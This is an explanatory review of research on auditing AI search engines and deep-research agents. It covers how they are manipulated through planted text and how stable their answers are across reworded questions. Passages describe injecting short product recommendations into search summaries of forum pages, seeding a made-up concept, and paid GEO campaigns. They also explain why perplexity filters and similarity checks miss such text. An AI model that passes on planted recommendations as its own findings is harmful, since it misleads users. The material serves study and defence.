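Zhang and colleagues studied deep-research agents, programs that split a question into many web searches and write a long report with citations. Many of these searches lead to the same few pages, often discussions on Reddit or other sites where anyone can write, so one page might influence an agent even though it searches widely.

To measure this, the researchers took 16 ordinary questions, such as how to cancel an internet contract or which antivirus software is best, and had a language model reword each one ten times, varying the grammar, formality, urgency and geographic detail. They grouped the resulting 176 questions into 11 topics and gave them to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. On at least ten of the topics, each agent retrieved at least one publicly editable page for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same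 YouTube video for all 11 wordings of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners.

For the attack, they chose the publicly editable page that each agent had retrieved most often on a topic. Whenever the agent retrieved that page, their software added about 13 words to the search engine's summary of it, recommending a fictitious product or service. The real page never changed, and the added text could affect the agent only if its own searches found the page. The table gives the results as a share of all runs, except in the last column.

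| Agent | Retrieved the altered page | Cited it | Named the fictitious product or service | Named it when the page was retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cited the planted text. According to the detailed results, this range, shown in the last column, is actually the share of reports that named the planted product or service among runs where the agent had retrieved the page. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports named it.

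Even at the lower figures, a short addition to one page influenced reports across many wordings. When the researchers altered three pages per topic, retrieval rose to between 66% and 88%, and between 33% and 46% of reports named the planted product or service. A campaign that spreads its text over several popular pages should therefore affect more wordings and leave an auditor fewer differences to find between the answers.

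But chance can make such an attack look targeted, as in the congestion-charge example. If 11 wordings were run once each, about three would produce a report that names the fictitious business at Co-STORM's average rate of 30.7%. A second round might affect three others. The published rates pool all the wordings on a topic, so they can't be used to separate an effect of wording from chance.

Some of the experiment's conditions also favoured the attacker. The researchers chose topics on which people often consult forums, selected pages that the agents had already retrieved for the same questions, and showed 80% of the wordings to the model that wrote the planted text. On supplements for weight loss, no agent retrieved an altered page. When the researchers later tried a more varied set of 460 questions about medical supplements, Co-STORM retrieved the altered text in 21.5% of runs and recommended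 a nonexistent compound in 10%. The influence of planted text therefore seems to weaken as the questions differ more in content, even if it survives rewording.

The three agents that Zhang and colleagues attacked used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may be harder to mislead. For commercial agents, the researchers only counted citations, because an attack would have required posting false recommendations on the live web. Publicly editable pages accounted for 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research, which cited one YouTube video about cancelling an internet contract 19 times. Only 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 citations were to such pages, so this kind of attack might hardly affect it.

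After an early draft became public, moderators of a forum on medical supplements reported ongoing attempts at such manipulation and changed their rules in response.

### Why simple anomaly checks failed

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether planted text stands out. One common filter discards text with unusually high perplexity, a measure of how hard a passage is for a language model to predict. They compared 300 altered search summaries with 300 unaltered ones of similar length. The planted text had slightly lower perplexity, because a language model had written it and forum users write less smoothly. A filter for high perplexity would therefore have discarded honest comments and kept the planted ones. Even when low perplexity was treated as the warning sign instead, the best of three such measures scored only 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

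They then compared whole reports, which is closer to what an auditor of rewordings does. For each successful attack, they used a standard score to measure how similar in meaning the altered report was to the unaltered report for the same question. The average similarity for each of the three agents was between 0.86 and 0.89, compared with 0.72 to 0.80 between unaltered reports for different questions on the same topic. On average, planting a recommendation therefore changed a report less than moving to another question on the topic did.

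This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem because some topics combined separate questions, such as how to cancel a contract and which phone number to call. Still, an auditor who scores the overall similarity of answers will probably miss a single planted sentence. Checking for a particular name or claim should work better, if the auditor knows what to look for.

### A made-up concept and a fake Google update

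Planted text can reach the answers of commercial AI search engines within days. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) invented a concept with no presence on the web and posted about it on public platforms that AI search engines often cite. They tested four English-language and six Chinese engines, and eight of the ten cited the posts within seven days. The fastest of the eight took 24 hours and the slowest more than five days.

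In a more sober summary of the results, *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, the trade journalist Matt Southern (2026) reported that four English-language engines cited the concept, but posts on other topics mostly did not appear. On topics with little competing content, Liu and colleagues found that one article on a frequently cited platform had more effect than over 20 posts on rarely cited ones. Forty posts on a self-hosted blog produced no citation within a week. Guerra and colleagues also found that the host is important.

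Liu and colleagues varied the platform, the number of posts and the time since publication. They did not set out to measure the effect of the user's wording, and any question about an unknown concept presumably has to include its name. They also do not claim that someone could reliably manipulate arbitrary answers this way. The experiment therefore supports the idea that planted content can succeed under a distinctive term, but provides no evidence about near-identical questions on an established subject.

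A smaller test involved a real company and a made-up event. In Search Engine Journal, a columnist describes testing AI Overviews together with a BBC journalist in January 2026. The columnist posted an AI-generated article on a personal blog about a fake update to Google's rankings, which the article said Google had approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, AI Overviews presented the update as fact. One success doesn't show how often such attempts work. AI Overviews would also have had many real pages to draw on for a general question about Google's recent updates, so a user who didn't mention the fake one might well have received an accurate answer.

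### Pro-Kremlin narratives

Political manipulation usually concerns subjects that many people have already written about. Researchers disagree about why chatbots sometimes cite pro-Kremlin websites, such as those of the Pravda network, which republishes Kremlin-aligned material in many languages. One explanation is that Russian actors are "grooming" language models by flooding the web with text for them to absorb. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) say in *SWARM* that large-scale campaigns of this kind contaminate both the text models train on and the pages they retrieve.

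Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argued for a different explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* According to Guerra and colleagues, that study linked Kremlin-linked sites in chatbots' responses to data voids rather than to a flood of disinformation. The two explanations are partly compatible, since a publisher can flood the web but succeed only where reliable pages are scarce. Two of the study's four researchers, Mykola Makhortykh and Maryna Sydorova, also worked on *SWARM*.

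The effect of wording depends on which explanation is right. A claim learned in training should affect answers to most wordings of a question. If data voids are responsible, the citations should appear mostly in answers about obscure claims, and less often when a user asks about the war in general terms. An auditor would then see a large gap between answers to a question that repeats a specific rumour and one that doesn't, but not necessarily between answers to two paraphrases that both repeat it.

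Such a gap would not settle whether manipulation took place. The 2025 study's subtitle attributes the references to "information gaps, not manipulation", while Guerra and colleagues describe the same cases as exploits by Kremlin-aligned actors. The disagreement is partly about intention. A propaganda site may publish a story for human readers, and an engine may cite it because nobody else covered the subject. The gap between wordings would look the same if the site had written the story for AI engines.

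To study how such narratives surface in ordinary search, Tonneau and colleagues selected twenty pro-Kremlin narratives and wrote two queries for each, one in the language of the propaganda and one neutral. For example, they paired "Western sanctions are ruining Europe's economy" with "effects of Western sanctions on Europe's economy". Native speakers translated the queries into nine languages, and automated browsers submitted them to Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo on 29 and 30 January 2024. Trained annotators judged that 388 of the 2,183 retrieved documents (18%) supported the narrative.

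The two queries in each pair are reframings, because one asserts the damage and the other asks about effects. The translations are closer to paraphrases, since they were meant to keep the same meaning, yet the share of supporting documents was 8% for Hindi, 20% for English and 36% for Russian. Changing only the language of a question can thus lead to very different evidence, presumably because people publish different things in each language, whether or not anyone planted pages for AI search. The annotators' judgments were only moderately consistent, so small differences between languages mean little, but labelling alone is unlikely to explain the gap between Hindi and Russian.

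The study also shows that an auditor can infer little from the identity of a source. A list of known propaganda websites identified only 35% of the supporting documents, and only 43% of the documents it flagged supported a narrative. Of the 251 supporting documents it missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz*, which argued that sanctions fail to hurt Russia and instead hurt Europe. If one wording of a question led an AI engine to this commentary and another didn't, the answers might take opposite sides even though no one had planted anything.

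### What commercial firms try to achieve

Many companies now sell generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing or placing content so that AI search engines mention or cite a client. Liu and colleagues bought one such service for $14. The vendor published 13 posts about a fabricated research topic on five platforms within 28 minutes. Within an hour, one AI search engine had cited a post and repeated details that had not appeared in its earlier answers. This was a single purchase on a topic with no competition, so it is weak evidence of the industry's success rate.

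Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation into the market for AI recommendations in China, describes how firms that plant content for AI search usually measure success. A firm agrees with its client on target engines and keywords, then asks the engines questions before and after publishing its material. Clients judge the result by whether the brand appears, whether the description is positive, and, most relevant to an audit by rewording, whether the brand appears consistently across several phrasings of the question. According to the newspaper, firms keep adjusting their material in response to these tests.

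A firm that works this way has a commercial reason to make its brand appear however the user words the question. If the brand appears for "Which smart health wristband should I buy?" but not for "Which brand of health wristband is better?", the firm will publish more material until it appears for both. An auditor who later compared the answers to those two questions would find the brand in each. Doorway pages created the same problem in early web search, but a GEO firm can also test its work by checking the AI's finished answers.

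The account is limited as evidence because it relies on interviews with people in the industry, contains no measured success rates, and concerns products rather than contested questions. Firms may promise more consistent answers across wordings than they can deliver. A media executive told Beijing Youth Daily that engines filter and weight what they collect, so low-quality promotional articles may have no effect on answers even if an engine finds them. A campaign might also produce consistent answers to the ten questions on its own list but not to unusual wordings, in which case an auditor would do better to test unusual wordings than obvious ones.

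Lian Yunbo, a specialist at a Chinese government research institute, told the newspaper that users should be suspicious when several AI answers suddenly describe a new brand as an established consensus in very similar words. This warning sign is almost the opposite of a gap between answers. Genuine agreement about a well-known product could also produce similar answers, so the sign is more informative for a brand or claim that hardly anyone had mentioned a few months earlier.

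### Which manipulation should leave a wording-specific shift

Whether planted content leaves a gap depends mainly on how evenly the engine retrieves it. As before, let $\theta_w$ be the chance that an answer to wording $w$ carries the planted claim. Let $e_w$ be the chance that the engine retrieves the planted page for that wording, and $m_w$ the chance that the claim then gets into the answer. Zhang and colleagues observed no mention of a planted product or service without retrieval, so

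$$\theta_w = e_w m_w.$$

If $m$ is the same for a targeted wording $b$ and a comparison wording $a$, the gap is $m(e_b - e_a)$. Suppose $m$ is 0.5, roughly the rate for Co-STORM and STORM. A page that the engine retrieves in 60% of runs for $b$ and never for $a$ produces a gap of 30 percentage points. A popular forum thread that it retrieves in 76% of runs for $b$ and 70% for $a$ produces a gap of only 3 points, although it influences more than a third of the answers to both wordings.

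The first pattern is most plausible when a campaign invents a name. If opponents of the congestion charge started calling it the "footfall levy" and published pages only under that name, a question about the footfall levy should lead to their pages, while a question about the congestion charge should lead mostly to newspapers and transport studies. The answers could differ greatly, but some of the difference would come from the loaded name itself, not from manipulation. A neutral-sounding new name, like those Guerra and colleagues gave to familiar concepts, would make a cleaner comparison.

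Answers may not differ at all among questions that contain the invented name. "Does the footfall levy hurt small shops?" and "Do footfall levies harm small shops?" should both retrieve the campaign's pages, because nobody else has used the term. An auditor who tested only paraphrases that included it would conclude that the answers were stable. The same applies to a false claim about a particular event, such as a rumour that 200 shops closed in the first week of the charge. Every wording that repeats the rumour can lead to the planted page, and an auditor can't remove the rumour without asking a different question.

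A campaign that adds its claim to a widely retrieved discussion should have effects scattered across wordings, and a firm that tests several phrasings should make the answers agree, at least for the phrasings it tests. Neither would normally shift the answer to just one wording.

In the original example, a campaign publishes a page for "harm" and none for "hurt", on a subject many others have written about. None of these experiments planted a page for one of two near-synonyms and then compared the answers. The other evidence suggests that any effect would be small, since engines rewrite the user's question, often search by meaning, and have many competing pages to choose from. An effect might still arise if a particular word survived the rewriting and few other pages used it. The auditor would then have to distinguish a small effect from the ordinary variation between answers to paraphrases.

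## How stability under rewording is measured

To distinguish a small effect of planted content from ordinary variation, an auditor has to measure both. To measure variation, researchers who study language models without web access write several wordings of a question, check that they mean the same thing, run each one several times, code the stance of every answer (for, against or neither), and summarise the codes as a number. Each step can create or hide differences between answers.

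### Writing and checking the paraphrases

Templates are the easiest way to produce paraphrases. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, put ten near-identical questions in front of each political statement, for example replacing "What is your opinion on the following proposition" with "What is your view", and left the statement itself unchanged. This controls the meaning tightly, but it only tests the words around the claim, so an auditor could not use it to check whether changing "hurt" to "harm" within the claim affects the answer.

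A language model can reword the claim itself. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, had GPT-4 write questions on more than 300 topics, with about five paraphrases of each. Paraphrases written by one model may all share its habits of phrasing. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) had five models revise its prompts to make them "clear and suitable for language models", which is not how most people type. People can write terser and clumsier wordings, but they work slowly, and someone with a view on congestion charges may word the question in a way that reflects it.

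To check that the paraphrases kept the same meaning, Moore and a colleague read all the English ones. They removed 3 of 657 on controversial topics and none of 396 on uncontroversial ones. One rejected pair asked whether the government should provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and whether providing one was the government's responsibility. A person could easily say yes to the first and no to the second. For the other languages, annotators judged whether all the wordings asked the same thing, and rated them as equivalent significantly more often than chance. This is a weak test, because a set can pass it and still contain many wordings that change the question. If a model answers those differently, it will look unstable even though it was asked different questions.

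Some researchers reverse a question on purpose. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs "Should men and women have the same rights?" with "Should men have more rights than women?", so that "yes" to each implies opposite stances. Reversal can expose a model that agrees with whatever the user suggests. But coding "yes" as the same stance on both questions gets the result backwards. Answering "no" to both isn't strictly a contradiction either, since a person might think women should have more rights.

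### Repeating the question and coding the answer

Röttger and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero so that one run per wording would be enough. This removes chance from the comparison but hides how close the model was to giving a different answer. They also reviewed 12 earlier studies that gave models the same political test, and concluded that six had very likely used a non-zero temperature and run each prompt only once. A study run that way can't separate the effect of wording from chance.

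The number of repeats an auditor needs depends on the model. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) submitted each survey respondent's profile to each model ten times. On one question, agreement between repeats was 0.97 for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash but only 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Even the most common of the ten answers could change if the ten runs were repeated.

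In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) asked eight models 42 questions about human nature, morality and reality, ten times each. Two answers from the same model to the same question differed 13% of the time on average, from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The researchers shuffled the answer options on every call, so the order of the options may explain some of these differences. If an auditor gave a model with the average rate two paraphrases of a question and the answers differed 13% of the time, that would not be unusual.

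When there are hundreds of answers, another model usually codes them. Röttger and colleagues checked GPT-4's coding of 200 answers against human labels and found it 99% to 100% accurate. The task was fairly easy, because they had told the models to take a clear side and only 10 of the 200 answers took neither. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) had models respond to politicians' social media posts. The judge model correctly coded 31 of 35 direct replies and 28 of 35 comments written to accompany a shared post.

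Coding errors can make a model's stance appear to change when it hasn't. If a judge miscodes a share $e$ of answers, independently of one another, and there are two possible codes, then two answers that take the same stance will get different codes with probability $2e(1-e)$. At the error rates in Osman and colleagues' small samples, that probability is 20% for replies and 32% for comments. More repeats average out random errors of this kind, but they don't help if a particular wording tends to produce a style of answer that the judge consistently misreads, such as a confident tone that it codes as support.

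It can also be hard to decide whether an answer counts as "neither". Osman and colleagues had two annotators examine 90 judgments from cases where different ways of asking had produced different stances. They found only 3 wrong labels from the judge, but 22 answers that agreed or disagreed weakly or with qualifications. A balanced answer about congestion charges that ends on the shopkeepers' worries could reasonably be labelled "for" or "neither", so an auditor needs to write a rule for such cases before seeing the answers.

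### A worked example

Suppose the auditor asks an engine about the congestion charge in four wordings, five times each. An answer counts as "for" if it accepts the claim that such charges hurt small shops.

| Wording | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a congestion charge **hurt** small shops? | neither | neither | for | neither | neither |
| Do congestion charges **harm** small shops? | for | neither | for | neither | for |
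| Is a congestion charge **bad** for small shops? | neither | neither | neither | for | neither |
| Are congestion charges **damaging** to small shops? | neither | neither | neither | neither | neither |

An auditor who ran each wording only once would see a single column. In run 1 only "harm" stands out, in run 2 nothing does, and in run 4 only "bad" does. The runs in a column are independent, so any run of one wording could have appeared beside any run of another. Of the 625 possible combinations, 38% single out "harm", 26% show no difference, 13% single out "hurt" or "bad", and 23% contain two or three "for" answers. Even all twenty runs may be too few to show that "harm" really differs, and a statistical test is needed to check.

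The simplest summary is pairwise agreement, the chance that two answers take the same stance. Let $p_a(s)$ be the share of answers to wording $a$ with stance $s$, and $n_a(s)$ the number of them among $n$ runs. Agreement between two wordings, and between two different runs of one wording, is

$$A_{ab}=\sum_s p_a(s)\,p_b(s),\qquad A_{aa}=\sum_s\frac{n_a(s)\,[n_a(s)-1]}{n(n-1)}.$$

Answers to "harm" agree with answers to the other three wordings 43% of the time on average, while those three agree with one another 76% of the time. This looks like strong evidence against "harm" until one notices that two answers to "harm" agree with *each other* only 40% of the time. Low agreement can mean that a wording produces different answers, or just that it produces unpredictable ones. To separate the two, the auditor can subtract:

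$$\Delta_{ab}=\tfrac12(A_{aa}+A_{bb})-A_{ab}.$$

With enough runs, $\Delta_{ab}$ approaches half the sum of the squared differences between the two wordings' stance shares, so it approaches zero when those shares are the same, even if the answers to each wording vary widely between runs. Here it averages 0.14 for pairs that include "harm" and −0.03 for other pairs. Researchers who studied cloaked websites used the same reasoning.

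Another common measure is the share of wording pairs whose majority stance differs. If $m_a$ is the most frequent stance for wording $a$, and there are $W$ wordings,

$$M=\frac{\#\{a<b: m_a\ne m_b\}}{W(W-1)/2}.$$

The majority stance is "for" in the answers to "harm" and "neither" in the answers to the others, so three of the six pairs differ and $M$ is 50%. If one more answer to "harm" had been "neither", $M$ would have been zero. The measure is easy to explain, but with few runs it can depend on a single answer.

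A distance between stance distributions uses all the answers. One version is half the sum of the absolute differences in stance shares:

$$D_{ab}=\tfrac12\sum_s|p_a(s)-p_b(s)|.$$

The distance between the answers to the "hurt" and "harm" wordings is 0.4, meaning that 40% of the answers would have to change stance to make the two distributions match. Chance alone pushes this distance above zero. If two wordings each had a true 20% chance of a "for" answer and an 80% chance of "neither", five runs of each would give a distance of 0.19 on average.

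Moore and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It measures how far each distribution lies from the average of the two, $m=\tfrac12(p_a+p_b)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}_{ab}=\tfrac12\sum_s p_a(s)\log_2\frac{p_a(s)}{m(s)}+\tfrac12\sum_s p_b(s)\log_2\frac{p_b(s)}{m(s)}.$$

It runs from 0 to 1, and for "hurt" and "harm" it is 0.12. The same gap scores 0.4 on one scale and 0.12 on another, so a distance is hard to interpret unless the auditor names the formula.

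Neither formula counts a move from "against" to "for" as bigger than a move from "neither" to "for". Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared models with survey respondents using the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how many steps along the scale the answers must move. Dividing this distance by the length of the scale gives 0.2 for "hurt" and "harm", and would give 0.4 if the same share of answers had moved from "against" to "for". The measure treats "neither" as a midpoint, which suits a balanced answer better than a refusal.

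### Comparing the sources

An AI search engine also cites pages, and these can change when the stance doesn't. If $S_a$ and $S_b$ are the sets of pages cited for two wordings, their Jaccard similarity is

$$J(S_a,S_b)=\frac{|S_a\cap S_b|}{|S_a\cup S_b|}.$$

Suppose one answer cites a city report, a newspaper and a university study, and another cites the newspaper, the city report and a campaign page. They share two of four distinct sources, so $J$ is 0.5, regardless of the order in which each answer lists them.

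Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes the order into account. It checks what share of the two lists matches at each depth $d$ and gives more weight to the top. For lists of length $k$, a version scaled so that identical lists score 1 is

$$\mathrm{RBO}=\frac{1-r}{1-r^k}\sum_{d=1}^{k} r^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|S_a^{(d)}\cap S_b^{(d)}|}{d},$$

where $S_a^{(d)}$ is the first $d$ sources for wording $a$, and $r$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls. With $r=0.5$ the two lists above score 0.38, and they would score 0.95 if both began with the city report and then the newspaper. The auditor's choice of $r$ therefore affects the result, and RBO only makes sense if the order of the citations reflects their importance. Both measures also depend on whether the auditor counts pages or whole websites, since two articles from one newspaper are a mismatch in the first case and a match in the second.

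### From factual prompts to political questions

Research on paraphrases began with tests of factual knowledge. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, a set of reworded fill-in-the-blank statements about simple factual relations, and tested whether a model gave the same answer to each wording. Models at the time often gave different answers. Studies in 2023 and 2024 focused on the format of test questions. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) found that small format changes and different ways of scoring multiple-choice answers affected results.

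Röttger and colleagues then tested contested questions using the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements with no neutral option. When not pressed to choose, the models often declined. Even the most compliant of the ten models gave no valid choice for about a quarter of the statements, and in a sample of such answers, 63% presented arguments for both sides. The researchers therefore added an instruction to pick an option "or I will lose my job", and gave two models the ten paraphrased templates.

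Mistral 7B contradicted itself on 14 of the 62 statements and GPT-3.5 on 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". When the models wrote free text, such as a blog post, and had to take a clear side, they contradicted themselves on 10 and 13 statements respectively. One dissenting answer out of ten is enough to count a statement as contradictory, so adding more wordings can raise these counts but never lower them. Forcing the models to take a side probably raised the counts too, since a model that would otherwise give a balanced answer had to pick one.

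A few months later, Moore and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that large models were about as consistent across paraphrases as people, or more so. The human baseline came from 81 participants who each answered every paraphrase of a question. The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest because their methods differed. Moore and colleagues tested mostly larger models, compared the probabilities that the models assigned to each option, and averaged the divergences, so small shifts on many questions would produce a low average divergence. Röttger and colleagues counted reversals, which is closer to what an auditor does when looking for one odd answer.

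Moore and colleagues also found that the chat models were less consistent on controversial topics than on uncontroversial ones. Some, including Llama 3, were very consistent across related questions about women's rights and very inconsistent across questions about euthanasia. An auditor therefore can't measure ordinary variation on one contested topic and assume that answers on another will vary by the same amount.

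### What newer models changed

Later studies generally found larger models more stable, with exceptions. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) asked models to vote on real motions under paraphrased instructions. Smaller models sometimes switched sides, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini remained highly stable. Röttger and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on more than a third of their statements, so stability seems to depend on the task as well as the model. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reports that larger models were generally more robust on World Values Survey questions, but all models remained sensitive to paraphrasing and option order.

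Osman and colleagues found that consistency did not steadily improve with model size, although they compared only fairly small models. Agreement across their five multiple-choice prompts peaked at 4 billion parameters for Gemma and 7 billion for Qwen, and fell for the larger versions. They also tested Gemma-3-12B on 2,000 cases. At least four of the five prompts gave the same stance in 73% of them, but the model's free-text reply matched that stance in only 60% of those cases. The prompts asked about agreement, support, favourability, alignment and compatibility, which aren't quite the same thing, so these figures probably overstate the effect of pure rewording.

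Much of the disagreement involved neutral answers. When Osman and colleagues excluded neutral and unsure responses, agreement rose from 54% to 70% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 50% to 68% for Gemma-3-12B. Instruction-tuned models also gave more neutral answers than their base versions (22% versus 3% for Gemma). A model that often answers neutrally can still be unstable, but its answers will mostly shift between neutral and one side.

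Stability also depends on what the researcher counts. Lopez-Sola and colleagues paraphrased all 18 items of a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The models' average scores on these four measures changed by only 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Individual answers can change in opposite directions and leave the average the same, so a stable average is weak evidence that any one answer is stable. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) both reworded a question about support for online content and reversed its five-point scale. The score moved by no more than one point for 71% of tweets and 80% of news items. But one point can be the difference between "neutral" and "support", which an auditor would count as a change of stance.

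The choice of questions also affects measured stability. *The Quine Test* (2026) kept a question only if at least five of six models gave the same majority answer when the two options swapped places. This is sensible for a test that compares models, but questions chosen for stability will understate how much answers vary on unscreened questions.

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the preferences they inferred from five small open models' short decisions on everyday dilemmas with those they inferred from long answers with 5, 10 or 20 arguments. The two sets were only weakly correlated. Preferences in the long answers were more consistent for everyday dilemmas than for questions about subjects such as crime and automation. AI search engines write mostly long answers, so an auditor shouldn't rely on results from one-word replies.

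### How much of the instability comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that earlier studies had exaggerated models' sensitivity to rewording because their scoring was too rigid. Some studies compared the probabilities of the option labels, and others searched the output for an exact string, so correct answers in an unexpected form were marked wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each, and had another model judge the answers. On one science benchmark, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 under the old scoring to 0.005. Labelling the answer options with numbers instead of letters had reversed the ranking of four open models on that benchmark. With the new scoring, the average correlation between their rankings under different templates rose from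 0.30 to 0.92.

This is good evidence that a poor scoring method can create most of the apparent sensitivity, but it doesn't show that individual answers were stable. When people checked the answers to a sample of questions, 73% of the questions had been answered correctly under all 12 templates or incorrectly under all 12. That share ranged from 52% on a hard science benchmark to 88% on short factual questions. The average could still hold steady because some answers became right under a new template while others became wrong. The templates mainly changed instructions and answer formats, so the results also don't show what happens when a synonym replaces a word in the question itself.

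The argument also applies to stance, but the remedy is less certain to work there. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer to compare with. A judge of stance has no such reference, so it must classify whether a paragraph about struggling shopkeepers amounts to agreement without one.

### Humanity's First Exam

The most recent large test of reliability is in Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), *Humanity's First Exam*. The Google researchers wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and asked 18 models each question six times. If a model answers a question correctly $c$ times out of six, its single-try score is $c/6$. The chance that four runs drawn from the six are all correct is $\binom{c}{4}/\binom{6}{4}$, and the score for a group multiplies this over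 its four questions:

$$R=\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

One wrong run lowers $R$ sharply. A model that gets 23 of the 24 runs in a group right has a single-try score of 96%, but its $R$ is only 5/15, or 33%. Across all the groups, the five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries and averaged 86% on $R$. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest $R$, at 92%.

Much of that drop comes from requiring every run to succeed. If each run failed independently 3% of the time, sixteen in a row would succeed only 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their failures were concentrated on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

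The most useful finding for an auditor is that, among the 12 best models, most groups with any failure had just one troublesome question, and different models often failed the same one. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which accounted for 78 wrong runs, while the other three versions together accounted for 11. Nobody had planted these failures, so a gap can be confined to one version, persist across repeated runs and appear in different companies' models without any manipulation.

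The 86% doesn't measure how often rewording changes an answer, because the versions within a group could rename objects or change the picture, and didn't have to keep the same correct answer. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On text-only groups, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%. The models couldn't search, so the results don't include the variation that changes in queries and retrieved pages add in a deployed AI search engine.

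### Why factual consistency does not settle stance

High accuracy on factual questions guarantees a minimum rate of agreement between answers to paraphrases. If a model answers each of two paraphrases correctly 97% of the time, and both have the same single correct answer, the two answers must match at least 94% of the time. A contested question has no single agreed answer, so a model could be almost perfect on facts and still divide its answers to a contested question evenly between two sides.

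Two answers can also take different stances without disagreeing about any fact. One might open with shops that lost customers after a congestion charge and end with cleaner air, while the other gives the same facts in reverse order. Both would pass a factual test, but they might well leave readers with opposite impressions.

When a factual question has an answer key, an auditor can tell whether a model's consistent answers are right or wrong. Consistency is harder to interpret on a contested question, where an engine whose stance stays the same under every wording may be summarising the evidence fairly, refusing to take sides, or repeating a campaign's page that it finds every time.

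## How much answers vary when nobody is manipulating them

Most of the models in those tests could not search the web. An auditor judging a difference between an AI search engine's answers has to know how much its answers vary when someone repeats a question exactly, changes only its punctuation, or asks it in the vocabulary of one side of a debate.

### Repeating the same question

In October 2023, four people typed the same 28 questions about Russia's war in Ukraine into Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat for *Stochastic Lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024). The researchers coded whether each answer matched a baseline that three of them had agreed on in advance. Two people using the same chatbot got differently coded answers to between 3% and 53% of the questions, depending on the pair. In one case Bard denied that Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas, and in another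 it treated this as a realistic possibility. If each person had used a different wording, an auditor could easily have blamed the wording for this contradiction. Google and Microsoft have since replaced Bard and Bing Chat, so the rates are out of date.

In a much larger test from July 2026, Busch-Geertsema and colleagues collected 60,000 answers from the public web interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity without logging in. They put each of 200 questions to each engine fifty times in Germany and fifty times in the United States. Every question called for a list, such as five robot vacuum cleaners that work well in apartments with pets. The figure mentioned at the start, that 32% of pairs disagreed about the first item, comes from this test. The first item changed at least once in 74% of the 1,200 combinations of question, engine and country, and all fifty runs returned the same list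 in only 65 combinations. On average, 60% of the distinct items in two lists from the same combination appeared in both, and the lists had an RBO (agreement in order, weighted towards the top) of 0.69.

New web pages are unlikely to have caused these differences. The median time between the first and last of ChatGPT's fifty runs was under seven minutes, and runs further apart in time were no less similar.

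Differences in the visible searches and sources also explained little of the variation. When two ChatGPT runs of a question used the same search query, their RBO was only 0.06 higher than when the queries differed, and for Perplexity it was 0.12 higher. Runs that shared more source websites gave only slightly more similar answers, with correlations no higher than 0.11. Even ChatGPT runs with the same query and the same cited websites averaged an RBO of 0.82. An auditor who records every visible query and link will therefore often see two answers differ for no visible reason. The remaining variation could come from pages the engine read but did not show, from the writing of the answer, or from the company's experiments on its users.

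How stable the answers were depended mostly on the particular question. Differences between questions accounted for 69% of the variation in RBO, compared with 3% for topic and 1% for engine. All the question characteristics the researchers coded, including topic, language and subjectivity, together explained only about a fifth of the differences between questions. An auditor therefore can't tell from reading a question how much its answers will vary.

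Subjectivity was the only coded property of the questions clearly associated with RBO. RBO was 0.22 higher for objective questions than for subjective ones (95% interval 0.12 to 0.32). This suggests that answers to contested questions vary more than answers to factual ones, but not all subjective questions are contested. For example, one asked for quirky sites from the early web, a topic few people campaign about.

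Answers to the 50 questions the researchers wrote themselves were also more stable, by 0.13 to 0.15, than answers to the 150 they took from existing collections. An auditor who writes tidy paraphrases may likewise underestimate how much answers to real users' questions vary.

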